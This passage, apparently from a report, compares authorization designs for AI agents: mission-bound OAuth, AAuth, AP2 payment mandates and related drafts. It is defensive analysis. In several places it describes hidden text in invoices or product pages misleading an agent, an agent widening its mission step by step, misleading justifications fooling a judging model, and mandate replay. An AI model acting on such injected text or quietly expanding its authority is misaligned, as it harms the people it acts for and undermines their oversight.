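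McGuinness addresses this with an optional second layer of checks, described in *What Runtime Enforcement Adds*. It tests an action against the mission when the agent tries to perform it, while the ledger's own policy determines the final result. This would catch a posting made just after Dana revoked the mission. It would probably still allow the bad $420 adjustment, because the amount, the resource and the state of the mission would all be valid. McGuinness puts comparing an agent's stated reasoning with its task outside the scope of both layers.

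Under the draft, the first layer is enough for low-risk work with narrow permissions and short-lived tokens. Dana's case may not qualify, because posting to the ledger counts as a consequential action, and the draft adds the second check at companies that have it.

### One identifier for every service

Every token under a mission carries the same mission identifier. An investigator could search for it in the logs of the ledger, a mail server and the supplier-records company, instead of matching entries by approximate time. But those services could also use it to link their logs and piece together what Dana was doing.

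Inside her own company, the shared mission identifier reveals little because the tokens already name her. It reveals more between companies, where it can link her activity even if each company knows her by a different name. McGuinness calls this linking intentional and leaves separate identifiers for each service to future work. The draft recommends giving each service its own token with only the permissions that service needs. The mail server would then receive the shared identifier but not the $500 limit.

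The help to investigators seems worth the loss of privacy for invoices, but it might not be for an agent that booked Dana's medical appointments and also dealt with her insurer.

### A task written inside the token

Cruz (2026), in *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0*, had proposed a different arrangement in February. That draft, which expired on 6 August, puts the details of the task in the token itself. Part of Agent A's token might read:

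```json
{
  "sub": "agent-a",
  "aap_task": {
    "id": "q3-reconciliation",
    "purpose": "reconcile_invoices",
    "data_sensitivity": "confidential",
    "created_by": "dana"
  },
  "aap_capabilities": [
    {
      "action": "ledger.post_adjustment",
      "constraints": { "max_requests_per_hour": 50 }
    }
  ]
}
```

Other fields can describe the agent's model and operator, the delegation chain and the actions that need a person's approval. The ledger could log the purpose and Dana's name without querying another server. Cruz also requires resource servers to evaluate the added fields before allowing an operation, so the task affects access decisions, a role McGuinness denies to the purpose label.

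Unlike McGuinness's draft, this one includes limits on how often an agent may act. An hourly limit resets on the hour, so Agent A could make 50 requests at 10:59 and another 50 at 11:00.

However, Cruz's design provides weaker evidence of Dana's approval than McGuinness's record, which documents it. Cruz expects that agents will typically use their own credentials to obtain tokens, through an OAuth procedure that doesn't involve a user. "created_by" would then identify Dana as the task's creator, but it wouldn't show that she had seen the permissions.

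Putting the task in the token also discloses it to every service that receives the token. This may suit a single company whose investigators can read the ledger's logs but not the authorization server's records. A stored mission seems better when tokens go to other companies or the work lasts for weeks, because it reveals less and Dana can revoke it in one place.

### Prospects for the draft

McGuinness's draft has many competitors. IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record a meeting five weeks before the draft appeared, where Fletcher reported 32 drafts on agents and delegation in the previous six months, too many for one person to read. A chair of the working group wanted to see mailing list discussion and people willing to implement a draft before giving it meeting time. In October, Flanagan reported in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026) that the group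 was re-examining some of OAuth's long-standing assumptions, and cautioned that discussing a proposal doesn't mean accepting it.

EmpowerID, which sells identity software, says that part of its approach draws on a handbook by McGuinness, which suggests that the idea appeals to at least one vendor. But the company uses its own term, "governed undertaking", so the statement isn't evidence that its product follows the draft.

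The basic draft is also only one part of a larger system. A company would need four companion drafts to get missions that end on completion, lookups at other companies, limits on totals and a check on each action. It might also want to move the mission record to a separate server that compliance staff could run. *Why a Mission Authority Server* describes this option, mainly for companies that use both OAuth and AAuth, which has its own missions.

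### Mission-Bound Authorization's answers to the five questions

1. Which software is acting? "client_id" identifies the agent that Dana approved, and "act" identifies a helper such as Agent B.
2. For whom is it acting? "sub" leads to Dana. The mission record also names whoever approved the task.
3. What may it do, and to which resource? The token can carry the action, the quarter and the $500 limit, provided the ledger can enforce them.
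4. Through what chain did its authority come? "act" lists the agents within one company, and the mission sets the most that any of them may do. The list doesn't cross to another company.
5. Why was the agent created, and is that task still live? The goal gives the reason for the task, though not necessarily for creating the agent. An active mission is one that nobody has revoked and that hasn't expired, even if the work is finished.

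## AAuth and the dispute over extending or replacing OAuth

McGuinness keeps the mission on an OAuth authorization server, which normally belongs to the organisation whose data the agent requests. AAuth, which doesn't build on OAuth, keeps it on a server that represents Dana. Its designer, Dick Hardt, edited the OAuth 2.0 standard in 2012 and now believes that agents need a different foundation. Version 11 of the Internet-Draft *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) is dated 25 September and expires on 29 March 2027.

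### A key for Agent A and a server for Dana

An OAuth client identifier is meaningful only to the server that issued it. In AAuth, Agent A has an identifier that any service can check, such as "aauth:agent-a@vendor.example", and its own signing key. A server called the agent provider vouches for the key with a token that should last no more than 24 hours. Agent A signs every request, so someone who copied only its tokens, as the Drift thieves did, couldn't use them. Agent A can also call a service it has never registered with. One passage of the draft allows self-hosted agents to vouch for themselves, but the design rationale rules this out.

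The person server represents the person or organisation the agent acts for. It stores missions, requests approvals, issues tokens and keeps a log. Suppose Dana's company runs one for its staff.

Each service chooses one of five arrangements. In the first, it relies on the agent's identity alone, and in the second, it runs its own sign-in. The person server isn't involved in the access decision in either case. In the third, the service relies on the person server to identify the person, and in the fourth, it requires approval for particular scopes. In the fifth, the service has its own policy server, called an access server, which issues the final token. Services receive missions only in the last three arrangements.

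### Dana's mission from proposal to completion

The reconciliation would start like this:

1. Agent A sends the person server a description of the work, the tools it wants and the services it expects to use.
2. Dana reads the proposal. She can change the wording or send Agent A questions through the server, and then approves it.
3. The server returns the approved mission and a person token for each approved service. A person token says whom Agent A acts for and grants no permissions.
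4. Agent A presents its person token to the ledger and asks for the scopes "invoices.read" and "adjustments.write". The ledger returns a signed statement of the access requested.
5. Agent A takes that statement to the person server, with a justification if it wishes. The server compares the request with the mission and its log, asks Dana if necessary, and issues an auth token.
6. Agent A uses the auth token at the ledger, signing each request.

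The approved mission might read:

```json
{
  "agent": "aauth:agent-a@vendor.example",
  "approved_at": "2026-10-06T09:00:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-31T23:59:59Z",
  "description": "Reconcile Q3 invoices. Post adjustments under $500.",
  "approved_tools": [
    { "name": "MatchInvoices", "description": "Compare invoices" }
  ],
  "approved_resources": [
    "https://ledger.example",
    "https://suppliers.example"
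  ]
}
```

A hash of this record becomes the mission's identifier. The main fields of the auth token would be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://person.example",
  "aud": "https://ledger.example",
  "ps": "https://person.example",
  "sub": "8f14e45fceea167a",
  "scope": "invoices.read adjustments.write",
  "mission_s256": "(hash of the approved mission)",
  "cnf": { "jwk": "(Agent A's public key)" },
  "iat": 1791277800,
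  "exp": 1791280800
}
```

This token identifies Dana by a pseudonym, the "sub" value, which the person server uses for her only at the ledger. The company could add her email address. Agent A appears only as a key.

The ledger also can't read the $500 limit, because it receives the hash and not the description. The person server evaluates requests for tokens, so one token could cover both $420 adjustments, or a $4,000 one, until it expired 50 minutes later. A companion draft lets a service require authorization for each call. Dana could then ask why a supplier was due $420. If hidden text had misled Agent A, the agent might still give a plausible answer, so she would have to check the invoice.

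The lists of services and tools do not limit what Agent A can use. During the mission, it may ask for access to another service, and the person server decides whether to grant it. Hardt acknowledges that the protocol does not enforce the tool list, because tools run where no other party can observe them. Agent A can report its actions to the mission log afterwards, but it writes those entries itself.

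If the work changes, Agent A can add an update to the log. Suppose a supplier bills September freight on 3 October. McGuinness's date limit would have kept Agent A from reading that invoice. Under AAuth, Agent A could propose an update to include late bills, and the server might accept the update itself or refer it to Dana. But an agent could start with a modest mission and widen it in small steps until the mission included something Dana would have refused at the start. Hardt recommends showing her the original description and all the accepted updates each time.

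When Agent A determines that it has finished, it sends a summary. If Dana accepts the summary, the mission ends and the server refuses further requests under that mission. This ties authority to the end of the work more directly than McGuinness's basic draft does, but it depends on Agent A proposing completion and Dana answering. The expiry date is optional, so a forgotten mission without one could stay active indefinitely. The protocol leaves it to a companion specification to define how Dana would end a mission herself.

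| | Mission-Bound Authorization | AAuth |
|---|---|---|
| What Dana approves | A list of permissions | A description in prose, with optional lists of tools and services |
| Access beyond the approval | The server must refuse it | The person server may allow it |
| Changes to the work | Not in the same mission | Updates in the log |
| End of the mission | Revocation or expiry | Also when Dana accepts that the work is complete |

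### Agent B as a sub-agent

AAuth treats Agent B as a sub-agent if it has the same provider as Agent A. Agent B gets its own key and an identifier such as "aauth:agent-a+lookup@vendor.example", but it may not make requests to the person server, so Agent A obtains a person token for it. Agent B presents that token to the supplier-records company, receives a statement of the access it needs and passes the statement back to Agent A. Agent A then asks the person server for an auth token tied to Agent B's key.

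Dana doesn't have to approve Agent B separately if she has already approved the access for Agent A. Agent A can pass on less access than it has, or refuse. A sub-agent cannot have sub-agents of its own, which keeps the structure simple but would rule out some of the longer chains that the "delegation_chain" proposal allows.

Chains get deeper when one service calls another. Suppose the supplier-records company has to query a tax registry to answer Agent B. The company signs the request with its own key and shows Dana's person server the token that Agent B presented, as evidence of whom it is working for. The person server then decides whether to authorize the query.

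AAuth does not require the new permission to be narrower than the old one, unlike most delegation proposals, which share a rule of attenuation. In Hardt's example, a flight-booking service asks a payment processor to charge a card, which neither the traveller nor the agent could do directly. Strict attenuation would block this legitimate request. AAuth instead relies on the person server to evaluate the request at each step, so a mistake could give a later service more authority than anyone intended.

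### Why AAuth tokens carry no delegation chain

Earlier versions of AAuth recorded upstream agents in an "act" field, which version 11 removed. Hardt argues that each service can already identify its immediate caller from the signature. The service has no relationship with the parties further back and can't evaluate them, and naming them would disclose which software Dana uses. The person server authorizes every step, so it can keep a record of the chain.

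The first part of this argument seems overstated. Version 11 also removed agent identifiers from the tokens that services read, so that a service couldn't favour one company's agents over another's. A service that receives such a token can verify the caller's key and Dana's pseudonym, but neither reveals the caller's name.

AAuth only partly meets others' needs for the chain. Liu and colleagues want a service to reject any chain that contains a revoked agent. In AAuth, the provider reports a compromised Agent A to the person server, which stops issuing tokens and passes the revocation on. A service that doesn't get the notice could accept an existing auth token for up to an hour. The supplier-records company has to rely on that notice because it has no list of agents to check.

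Kuehlewind and Birkholz argue that an audit must connect intent, delegation, authorization and what the agent did. The person server has much of this information, and the mission hash could link its log to the ledger's log. But the supplier-records company would need Dana's company to explain who had passed the work to Agent B, much as Services Australia needed OpenAI to explain the Medicare breach. Keeping a copy of the delegation chain elsewhere would be valuable if the person server were compromised or its operator had something to hide.

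Hardt's point about disclosure is still a good one, though the "delegation_chain" draft partly addresses it by letting a token carry a reference to a stored chain.

### One person for each agent

Hardt requires the person server to tie each agent to exactly one person, so that somebody is accountable for everything it does. A trainee couldn't use Agent A to reach records that only Dana may see, because the trainee would need a separate agent. If Dana changed departments, the company would have to revoke her tie to Agent A before her successor could take it over, giving someone a chance to ask what the agent was for.

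Under the rule, the "person" can be the company itself, in which case the person server's records might lead to a legal department instead of to Dana. An agent can also work without a person server at services that don't require one, and the protocol then doesn't enforce the link.

### Why the mission is written in prose

Hardt distinguishes decisions a policy engine can make the same way every time, such as whether an agent has permission to read certain data, from decisions it can't make, such as whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. AAuth leaves the first kind to scopes and the services' own rules, and uses missions for the second.

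Hardt also cites past failures. Rich Authorization Requests need agreed types, which become unmanageable across arbitrary services. User-Managed Access, an earlier protocol for sharing data between organisations, stalled because the parties couldn't agree on what permissions meant. Hardt concludes that the person server should evaluate requests because only it has the mission, the history and a way to reach Dana.

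This argument is persuasive for Agent B's dealings with unfamiliar companies. It is less persuasive for the $500 limit, which Dana's ledger could enforce with one comparison if it received the number. Putting the limit in prose makes enforcing it a matter of judgement. The draft also allows software, which may be another AI system, to make that judgement on Dana's behalf, and the justification that Agent A wrote could mislead it. The server must keep the agent's claims separate from the service's own description, and may not decide on the claims alone when that description is available. These rules reduce the risk, but they can't ensure that two similar requests get the same answer.

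### The privacy cost of the person server

Whenever a service relies on the person server for authorization, the server receives information about which service the agent is requesting, with what scope and under which mission. For one finance task, that may be no more than an employer would expect to know. But a person who used one server for work, medical appointments and banking would give its operator a record of all three. An attacker who took over the server could affect every agent and mission it managed, and one who stole its signing key could forge identities at every service that trusted the server.

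Hardt's main answer is that people choose their own person server and can move to another. Dana probably can't, because her employer would choose the one she uses for work.

In return, services don't see the mission's text, and each gets a different pseudonym for Dana. But every service Agent A uses under the mission receives the same key and mission hash, so services could still link Dana's activity, as they could with McGuinness's shared identifier.

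### Combining existing standards

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents don't need a new protocol. It treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program, because companies already have standards for identifying workloads. Each agent would get one identifier and short-lived credentials tied to a key, then use OAuth to obtain access. In slides for an IETF meeting, Kasselman and colleagues criticised the "tendency to invent new 'AI' protocols" and proposed filling specific gaps instead.

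One of their rules is that the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials, because text hidden in an invoice might cause it to reveal them. Bu (2026) makes the related suggestion in *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)* that the component that uses the credentials should have its own narrow policy, which would still apply if the planner were compromised.

The draft's stated aim is to give agents access "at the right time for the right reason", and it defines the mission as the task or objective an agent pursues. It assumes that a planning step will turn the mission into permissions before the agent requests any, but leaves the method out of scope. OAuth could then transmit the "invoices.read" permission correctly even if the planning step had misinterpreted what Dana wanted.

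In an early article, McGuinness called AAuth a better base than OAuth for a design starting from scratch, but objected that it did not support missions. After Hardt added them, McGuinness withdrew the objection in *AAuth now has a mission layer*. McGuinness has nevertheless written a mission draft for OAuth, probably because so many companies already use it.

### The case for starting again

Hardt argues against extending OAuth on the grounds that its basic assumptions are wrong for agents. Clients have no identity of their own and must register with each server. Tokens are usually valid for whoever holds them. The service doesn't sign a statement of what it is being asked for, and OAuth has no built-in missions or common audit log. Hardt points to the Model Context Protocol, which adopted OAuth and soon needed automatic registration because agents can't register everywhere in advance. Automatic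 registration gave an agent a different identifier at each server.

OAuth extensions already address several of these gaps. OAuth tokens can be tied to keys, and Hardt recommends that method for existing deployments. McGuinness's draft adds missions, and the Identity Assertion Authorization Grant helps with access between companies. Hardt replies that adding so many parts loses the coherence of a single design. A full version of McGuinness's system would need four companion drafts, which supports Hardt's view, although AAuth also depends on companion drafts for important functions.

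The dispute depends largely on how often agents will use services that their owners have no relationship with. Hardt says existing workload identity standards operate within one company's trust domain. If Agent A only uses Dana's ledger, the company can register it once, and a new protocol would add little. But registration becomes a burden for Agent B if it contacts a new supplier every day.

AAuth removes the registration, but the decision about whom to trust still has to be made. A person token shows that the same person has returned, but doesn't prove who that person is. A supplier would probably want some agreement with Dana's company before releasing bank details, whichever protocol carried the request.

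A service can move from OAuth to AAuth gradually by keeping its OAuth login and wrapping the resulting token so that it works only with the agent's signature.

### Thirty-two drafts without an agreed problem

On 1 June 2026, Fletcher reported a count of 32 agent drafts from a six-month period to the OAuth group. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had searched for the drafts and sorted them into five categories. Seven dealt with the mechanics of delegation. According to the IETF minutes, Fletcher asked how many of the drafts anybody had deployed and how many were AI-generated. One that Fletcher had agreed to review turned out to have no substance.

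Bjorn Hjelm, another participant, objected that people were proposing solutions before they had agreed on the problem, and were using different words for the same things. Hardt suggested that every draft define its problem and explain why nothing else could solve it. Hardt also told the meeting that AAuth had three deployments, with four more on the way. Version 11 lists four implementations, all described as exploratory, so the protocol has working code but little evidence yet from everyday use.

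The two camps were closer at the meeting than their drafts suggest. Hardt said that people well served by OAuth should keep using it, and that small improvements to it were useful. Kasselman wanted practical fixes for existing systems now, but accepted that the infrastructure might need a larger overhaul, which could take nearly a decade. Fletcher wanted a way to represent delegation that could do more than "sub" and "act", while Hardt had taken the opposite approach and removed the chain.

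The group's proposed new charter leaves room for both approaches. The IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* (2026), which was open for comment until 31 May, includes an item called "Complex Delegation", which covers "new mechanisms or/and extensions" for agents that act on behalf of users, including across organisations. An earlier version used the phrase "identity and authorization chaining", according to an email thread that includes a reply from Cooley (2026), one of the IETF's security directors. The new wording would allow work on how an agent first gets its authority. The charter sets no deadline for this item. A chair said in June that the group could discuss AAuth first and decide later whether AAuth needed a separate group.

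According to IETF records, the OAuth group's session on 23 July included a presentation on use cases and gaps in agent authorization. This at least addressed Hjelm's complaint.

The clearest decision by autumn favoured existing standards. Yaron Sheffer, whose review prompted Bu's comments, had urged that the work by Kasselman and colleagues continue in WIMSE, the IETF group on identifying programs across different systems. By 9 September, WIMSE had adopted their draft and replaced it with its own version. Adoption makes the group responsible for the draft but doesn't make it a standard. Version 11 of AAuth, published on 25 September, was still an individual submission.

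### AAuth's answers to the five questions

1. Which software is acting? The person server can identify each agent, including Agent B. A service that reads a person token or auth token sees only the agent's key.
2. For whom is it acting? The person server ties each agent to one person or organisation. Services normally see a pseudonym for Dana.
3. What may it do, and to which resource? Scopes give the broad permission at a named service. The $500 limit stays in the mission's prose unless the ledger has a rule of its own.
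4. Through what chain did its authority come? The person server keeps the chain, and tokens omit it. Later services may receive permissions that earlier ones didn't have.
5. Why was the agent created, and is that task still live? The mission describes the task, though not necessarily why anyone created the agent. It ends when Dana accepts that the work is complete, but it may stay active if nobody proposes completion or sets an end date.

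## Payments: signed statements of what the buyer wanted

Hardt wrote AAuth's missions in prose partly because unrelated companies had failed to agree on what permissions meant. Shopping needs a smaller vocabulary, since most purchases can be described by a product, a shop, a price and a date. In September 2025 Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets a buyer sign limits on these details before an AI agent spends any money. The signed statement is called a mandate.

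### Buying shoes with Dana present

Suppose Dana asks a shopping agent for "running shoes, under $120, by Friday". The agent finds a pair for $109, plus $8 for shipping. If Dana is there to approve the order, the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has the purchase go roughly like this:

1. The shop signs a checkout that lists the shoes and the total of $117.
2. The agent drafts two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers the order, and the Payment Mandate covers the charge to Dana's card. Both contain a hash of the shop's signed checkout.
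3. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in Dana's digital wallet, shows her the mandates. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the wallet software signs them. This software may not rely on a language model.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which may be the same wallet. The provider checks the mandate and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop checks that the order is the one it signed, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that order.
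6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

If the agent tried to use Dana's approval to buy a $170 pair, the new checkout would have a different hash, so the shop would refuse the order.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows the company that provides the agent to sign the mandates in Dana's place, as a statement that she approved. That is simpler to set up, but if Dana later had a dispute with that company, the company itself would have signed the main evidence against her.

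### Buying shoes while Dana is away

Suppose that on Tuesday no suitable pair costs less than $120. Dana can sign two "open" mandates, which set limits without naming a final order. In simplified form:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "checkout.line_items",
      "items": [{
        "id": "shoes",
        "acceptable_items": [
          { "id": "RUN-214-9", "title": "Road shoe, blue, size 9" },
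          { "id": "RUN-377-9", "title": "Road shoe, grey, size 9" }
        ],
        "quantity": 1
      }] },
    { "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "shop-1", "name": "Shoe Shop" }] }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "(the agent's public key)" },
  "exp": 1791590399
}
```

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 11999 },
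    { "type": "payment.execution_date", "not_after": "2026-10-09T23:59:59Z" },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "(hash of the open Checkout Mandate)" }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "(the agent's public key)" },
  "exp": 1791590399
}
```

These limits only partly match what Dana asked for. The standard limit on goods works by identifier, so "running shoes" has become two product numbers. The price limit applies to the whole payment, so the $109 pair with $12 express shipping would fail at $121. The date limit controls only when the agent pays, so a $117 order paid for on Friday would pass every check even if the shoes arrived the following Tuesday.

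Developers could also get the amount wrong. AP2 defines the limit in whole cents, yet one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. A developer who copied that style and wrote 120.00 to mean $120 would cap the purchase at $1.20 under the definition.

When the price drops on Thursday, the agent signs two "closed" mandates for the actual order with its own key. As with offline narrowing of credentials, it can do this without contacting Dana. The open mandates resemble a mission, except that the agent carries them instead of leaving them on a server. Hashes connect all the documents:

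| Document | Signed with the key of | Contains a hash of |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Dana or the agent's provider | |
| Open Payment Mandate | Dana or the agent's provider | The open Checkout Mandate |
| Checkout | The shop | |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The agent | The checkout and the open Checkout Mandate |
| Closed Payment Mandate | The agent | The checkout and the open Payment Mandate |
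| Checkout Receipt | The shop | The closed Checkout Mandate |
| Payment Receipt | The payment processor | The closed Payment Mandate |

### What the shop, the bank and an arbitrator can read

| Party | What it checks at the time | What it can read afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Signatures on the Checkout Mandates, its own checkout, the limits on products and shops | The order and the limits that applied to it |
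| Credential provider and card network | Signatures on the Payment Mandates, the limits on amount and date | The shop, the amount, the card and the payment limits |
| Payment processor | That the payment matches the checkout | The payment details |
| Dana's bank | Its usual card checks | The payment details, if the network passes on the Payment Mandate |
| Arbitrator | All the signatures, hashes and limits again | Both sets of documents |

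The shop doesn't need to know Dana's $120 limit. If it knew, it might raise the price to $119. One company may fill several roles, though, so a shop that processed its own payments would learn the limit. The bank doesn't need to know what she bought. If Dana had approved six pairs at three shops, the agent should show each shop only the entries that apply to that shop's order.

An arbitrator, such as the card network in a disputed charge, needs both halves. The arbitrator can recompute the hashes to confirm that the payment, the order and Dana's limits belong together. AP2 doesn't define how long anyone must keep these documents or who should bear a loss. It also has no automatic way to fetch the Checkout Mandate, so a bank would have to ask the shop or the agent for it.

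### Using one mandate twice

A genuine mandate can still cause a wrong payment if the agent resends its request because the shop's reply is slow, or if someone copies the mandate from a debugging log. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, eBay researchers Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in the first version of AP2. They argue that the protocol didn't require anyone to record that a mandate had been used, and that it left each deployment to check that the mandate was going to the intended merchant.

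Their remedy is a verifier that sits between agents and shops and makes two extra checks. First, it computes a hash of the circumstances and compares it with one in the signed mandate:

```
context hash = SHA-256(task, agent, merchant, scope)
```

A mandate for one shop would fail at another because the merchant is different. The verifier also checks whether the mandate's nonce, a single-use value, is on a list of nonces already used. It checks the list and adds the nonce in a single step, because otherwise two copies arriving together could both pass before the verifier recorded either.

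In simulations, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry times stopped none of the attacks. The full version stopped them all without rejecting honest requests, and took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second. The perfect detection rate is unsurprising, since each attack broke a rule the verifier was written to enforce. The more informative result is that neither the nonce nor the context hash was enough alone. The nonce stopped repeated use at the same shop but not redirection to another, and the context hash stopped redirection but not repeated use.

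The verifier deletes nonces after 60 seconds and rejects mandates older than that. This limit would suit a closed mandate signed at checkout but not an open one that lasts until Friday. Lan and colleagues say that the verifier needs no change to the mandate format, although it depends on a nonce and a context hash inside the mandate.

Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added defences by tying each closed Payment Mandate to one signed checkout and each open mandate to one agent's key. But suppose Dana had allowed two shops, and the agent ordered a pair from each at the same moment. Both orders would fit her limits, and neither shop would know about the other order. AP2 forbids the agent to place the second order unless the first shop has rejected its order, and credential providers "may" reject overlapping mandates. Requiring them to do so would be safer, because the protocol treats every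 agent as a potential attacker.

### Records from the card networks

*Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft Mastercard developed with Google, is a closely related format with three signed layers. The credential provider issues the first, which connects Dana's card to a key on her device and lasts about a year. Dana uses the second to set limits that last from 24 hours to 30 days. The agent signs the third for a particular purchase, and it lasts about five minutes. Software can enforce the limits on the amount and the merchant, but the brand, colour and size are included only as information.

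Neither format handles a continuing task easily. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that may spend $300 a month on groceries. If the agent has already spent $250, a $70 order exceeds the limit even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. AP2 has a budget limit for repeated payments, but somebody must keep the running total.

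EMVCo, the technical body that maintains common specifications for card payments, has proposed a shared service where shops, banks and networks could register the buyer's instructions and look them up before, during and after a payment. The proposal was open for comment until 30 September 2026. The service would make payments more like a stored mission, and would reduce privacy in a similar way if one operator could see many of a person's purchases.

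Adoption is at an early stage. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built their own to test it. Google and Mastercard have given their formats to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for passkeys. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO group that will develop the formats, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). Adyen, Fiserv and other payment companies expressed support for Verifiable Intent at its launch, as The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* reports, but Mastercard had not yet built it into its own agent payment service.

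Dai Nippon Printing, a Japanese company, has begun providing credentials that show whom a shopping agent acts for and what authority it has, according to Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay*.

Buyers may also prefer to stay involved. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) cites a survey in which 56% of consumers said they would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

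### Why shopping is easier to describe than office work

Dana can state most of what she wants from a purchase before the agent starts. The shop already gives each product a number and a price in dollars, so software can check the order against her limits. Nobody can specify Agent A's adjustments in advance in this way.

A purchase also has a clear end. Once the shop and the processor accept the order, the agent can tell from their receipts that it has used up an ordinary open mandate. An agent doing bookkeeping gets no comparable receipt when the books are correct.

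The parties also have money at stake if a buyer disputes a charge. The shop wants to prove that Dana allowed the order, Dana wants to prove that the agent exceeded her limits, and the card network has to decide between them. All three therefore have an incentive to keep their parts of the record. In Dana's office, a missing reason mostly causes trouble for whoever investigates months later, so the people who could write it down have less incentive to do so.

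### What the mandate leaves out

Suppose Dana needs the shoes for a race on Saturday. The mandates contain two product numbers, a price limit and a date, but nothing about the race. If the organisers cancel the race on Wednesday, the agent can still buy the shoes on Thursday. AP2 recommends short expiry times and a way for users to manage active mandates, but the checks it lists for shops don't include asking whether the buyer has changed her mind.

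A developer could define a new limit called "purpose", but a shop that didn't recognise it would have to reject the order. Recording the purpose in an information-only field instead would avoid that problem and might help an arbitrator, but the shop would learn more about Dana than it needs to know.

The mandate also can't show why the agent chose the blue pair over the grey. The blue pair may have had better reviews, or its product page may have contained hidden instructions to choose it. Both pairs are on Dana's list, so the signed records could be the same in either case, much like those for the two $420 adjustments. AP2's rationale for accepting this risk is that her limits cap the damage.

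The cap protects Dana less if the hidden text affects the agent before she signs. The agent drafts the mandates, so it could put the wrong shoes on the list, and she might not notice. Aviv and colleagues conclude that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. Lan and colleagues say their verifier can't solve this problem either.

### One authority record for people and agents

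A company also needs to know whether the person behind a payment still has the authority to spend its money. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking agents against the same record that governs employees. All five authors are executives of ChainIT, which sells identity and payment software.

The company's record lists who may act, in what role, for what purpose and within what limits. Suppose it allows Dana to pay suppliers up to $10,000. She could authorize Agent A only to refund billing errors to existing suppliers, up to $500 per payment and $5,000 in total, until 31 October. Her grant is a permanent record, but the system checks it against the company's current record before each payment. If Dana has lost her authority, Agent A's next payment should fail, as should a payment by a clerk to whom she delegated the same job.

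A $420 refund would go through these steps:

1. The system computes a hash of the exact payment, including the payee and the amount.
2. A rules engine checks the payment against the company's record, Dana's grant and any other evidence the company requires.
3. The company's settings turn the results into a decision, such as allow, hold or ask a person.
4. If the decision is to allow the payment, the system reserves $420 of the remaining budget. Two simultaneous payments therefore can't both use the last $500.
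5. The system issues a credential for that one payment, and the payment service uses it up when it sends the money.

If Agent A wanted to pay a new supplier or exceed $500, a person with separate authority would have to approve the exact payment.

Like *Overlaying Governance*, ChainIT's design makes an agent's access depend on a person's, but it also adds a permitted purpose and ties each approval to one payment. The rules engine can return only true or false, so the company would have to turn "refund billing errors" into a condition the engine can test, such as whether there is a matching credit note. Without such a condition, a bad $420 payment to an existing supplier would probably pass. Blackburn and colleagues present an architecture and an example scenario, so there is no evidence yet of how well the design works in a company.

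### The payment schemes' answers to the five questions

1. Which software is acting? When Dana is away, AP2's mandates contain the agent's public key. Someone needs a separate register to connect that key with a named agent.
2. For whom is it acting? The signature may lead to Dana's own credential or only to the agent provider's statement that she approved.
3. What may it do, and to which resource? The mandates can specify the products, the shops, the amount and the payment date.
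4. Through what chain did its authority come? The signatures connect Dana's limits to the agent's order. AP2 leaves delegation to a second agent out of scope.
5. Why was the agent created, and is that task still live? AP2 has no standard field for the reason. An ordinary mandate ends with a successful purchase or its expiry date, even if Dana stopped wanting the shoes before then. *Provable Authority* records a permitted purpose and checks whether the grant is still valid, but a valid grant may outlast the task.

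## Experiments on checking actions against a stated purpose

Requesters on the health networks declare their own purpose, and McGuinness's mission draft leaves it to other software to judge whether an action serves the task. A record that lists "reconciliation" as the purpose would be more useful if someone other than Agent A could check it. A theory from 2012 describes what an auditor can infer about purpose from a log. More recently, researchers have tested whether software, often another language model, can compare an agent's requests with its task before the agent acts.

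### Purpose as part of a plan

Earlier research on purpose rules assumed that somebody had already labelled each action with its purpose. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) argued that such a label is true if someone chose the action as part of a plan for achieving that purpose. The plan doesn't have to succeed, so a doctor who orders a test to reach a diagnosis orders it for treatment even if the test finds nothing. But the action must be able to contribute to the purpose. Sending a record to a specialist isn't for treatment if the doctor already knows the diagnosis and a second opinion would add nothing.

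They describe planning with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choices with uncertain results. It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world, such as "the X-ray is unclear"
- A, the possible actions, including stopping
- t(s, a), the probability of each next state after action a in state s
- r(s, a), a score for how well action a in state s serves the purpose
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less

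The value of an action is then its own score plus the discounted value of what can follow:

```
Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ t(s, a)(s′) × V(s′)
V(s)    = the highest Q(s, a) for any action a
```

An action can be for the purpose only if no other action in that state has a higher value. Any action other than stopping must also have a value above zero, which is the value of stopping.

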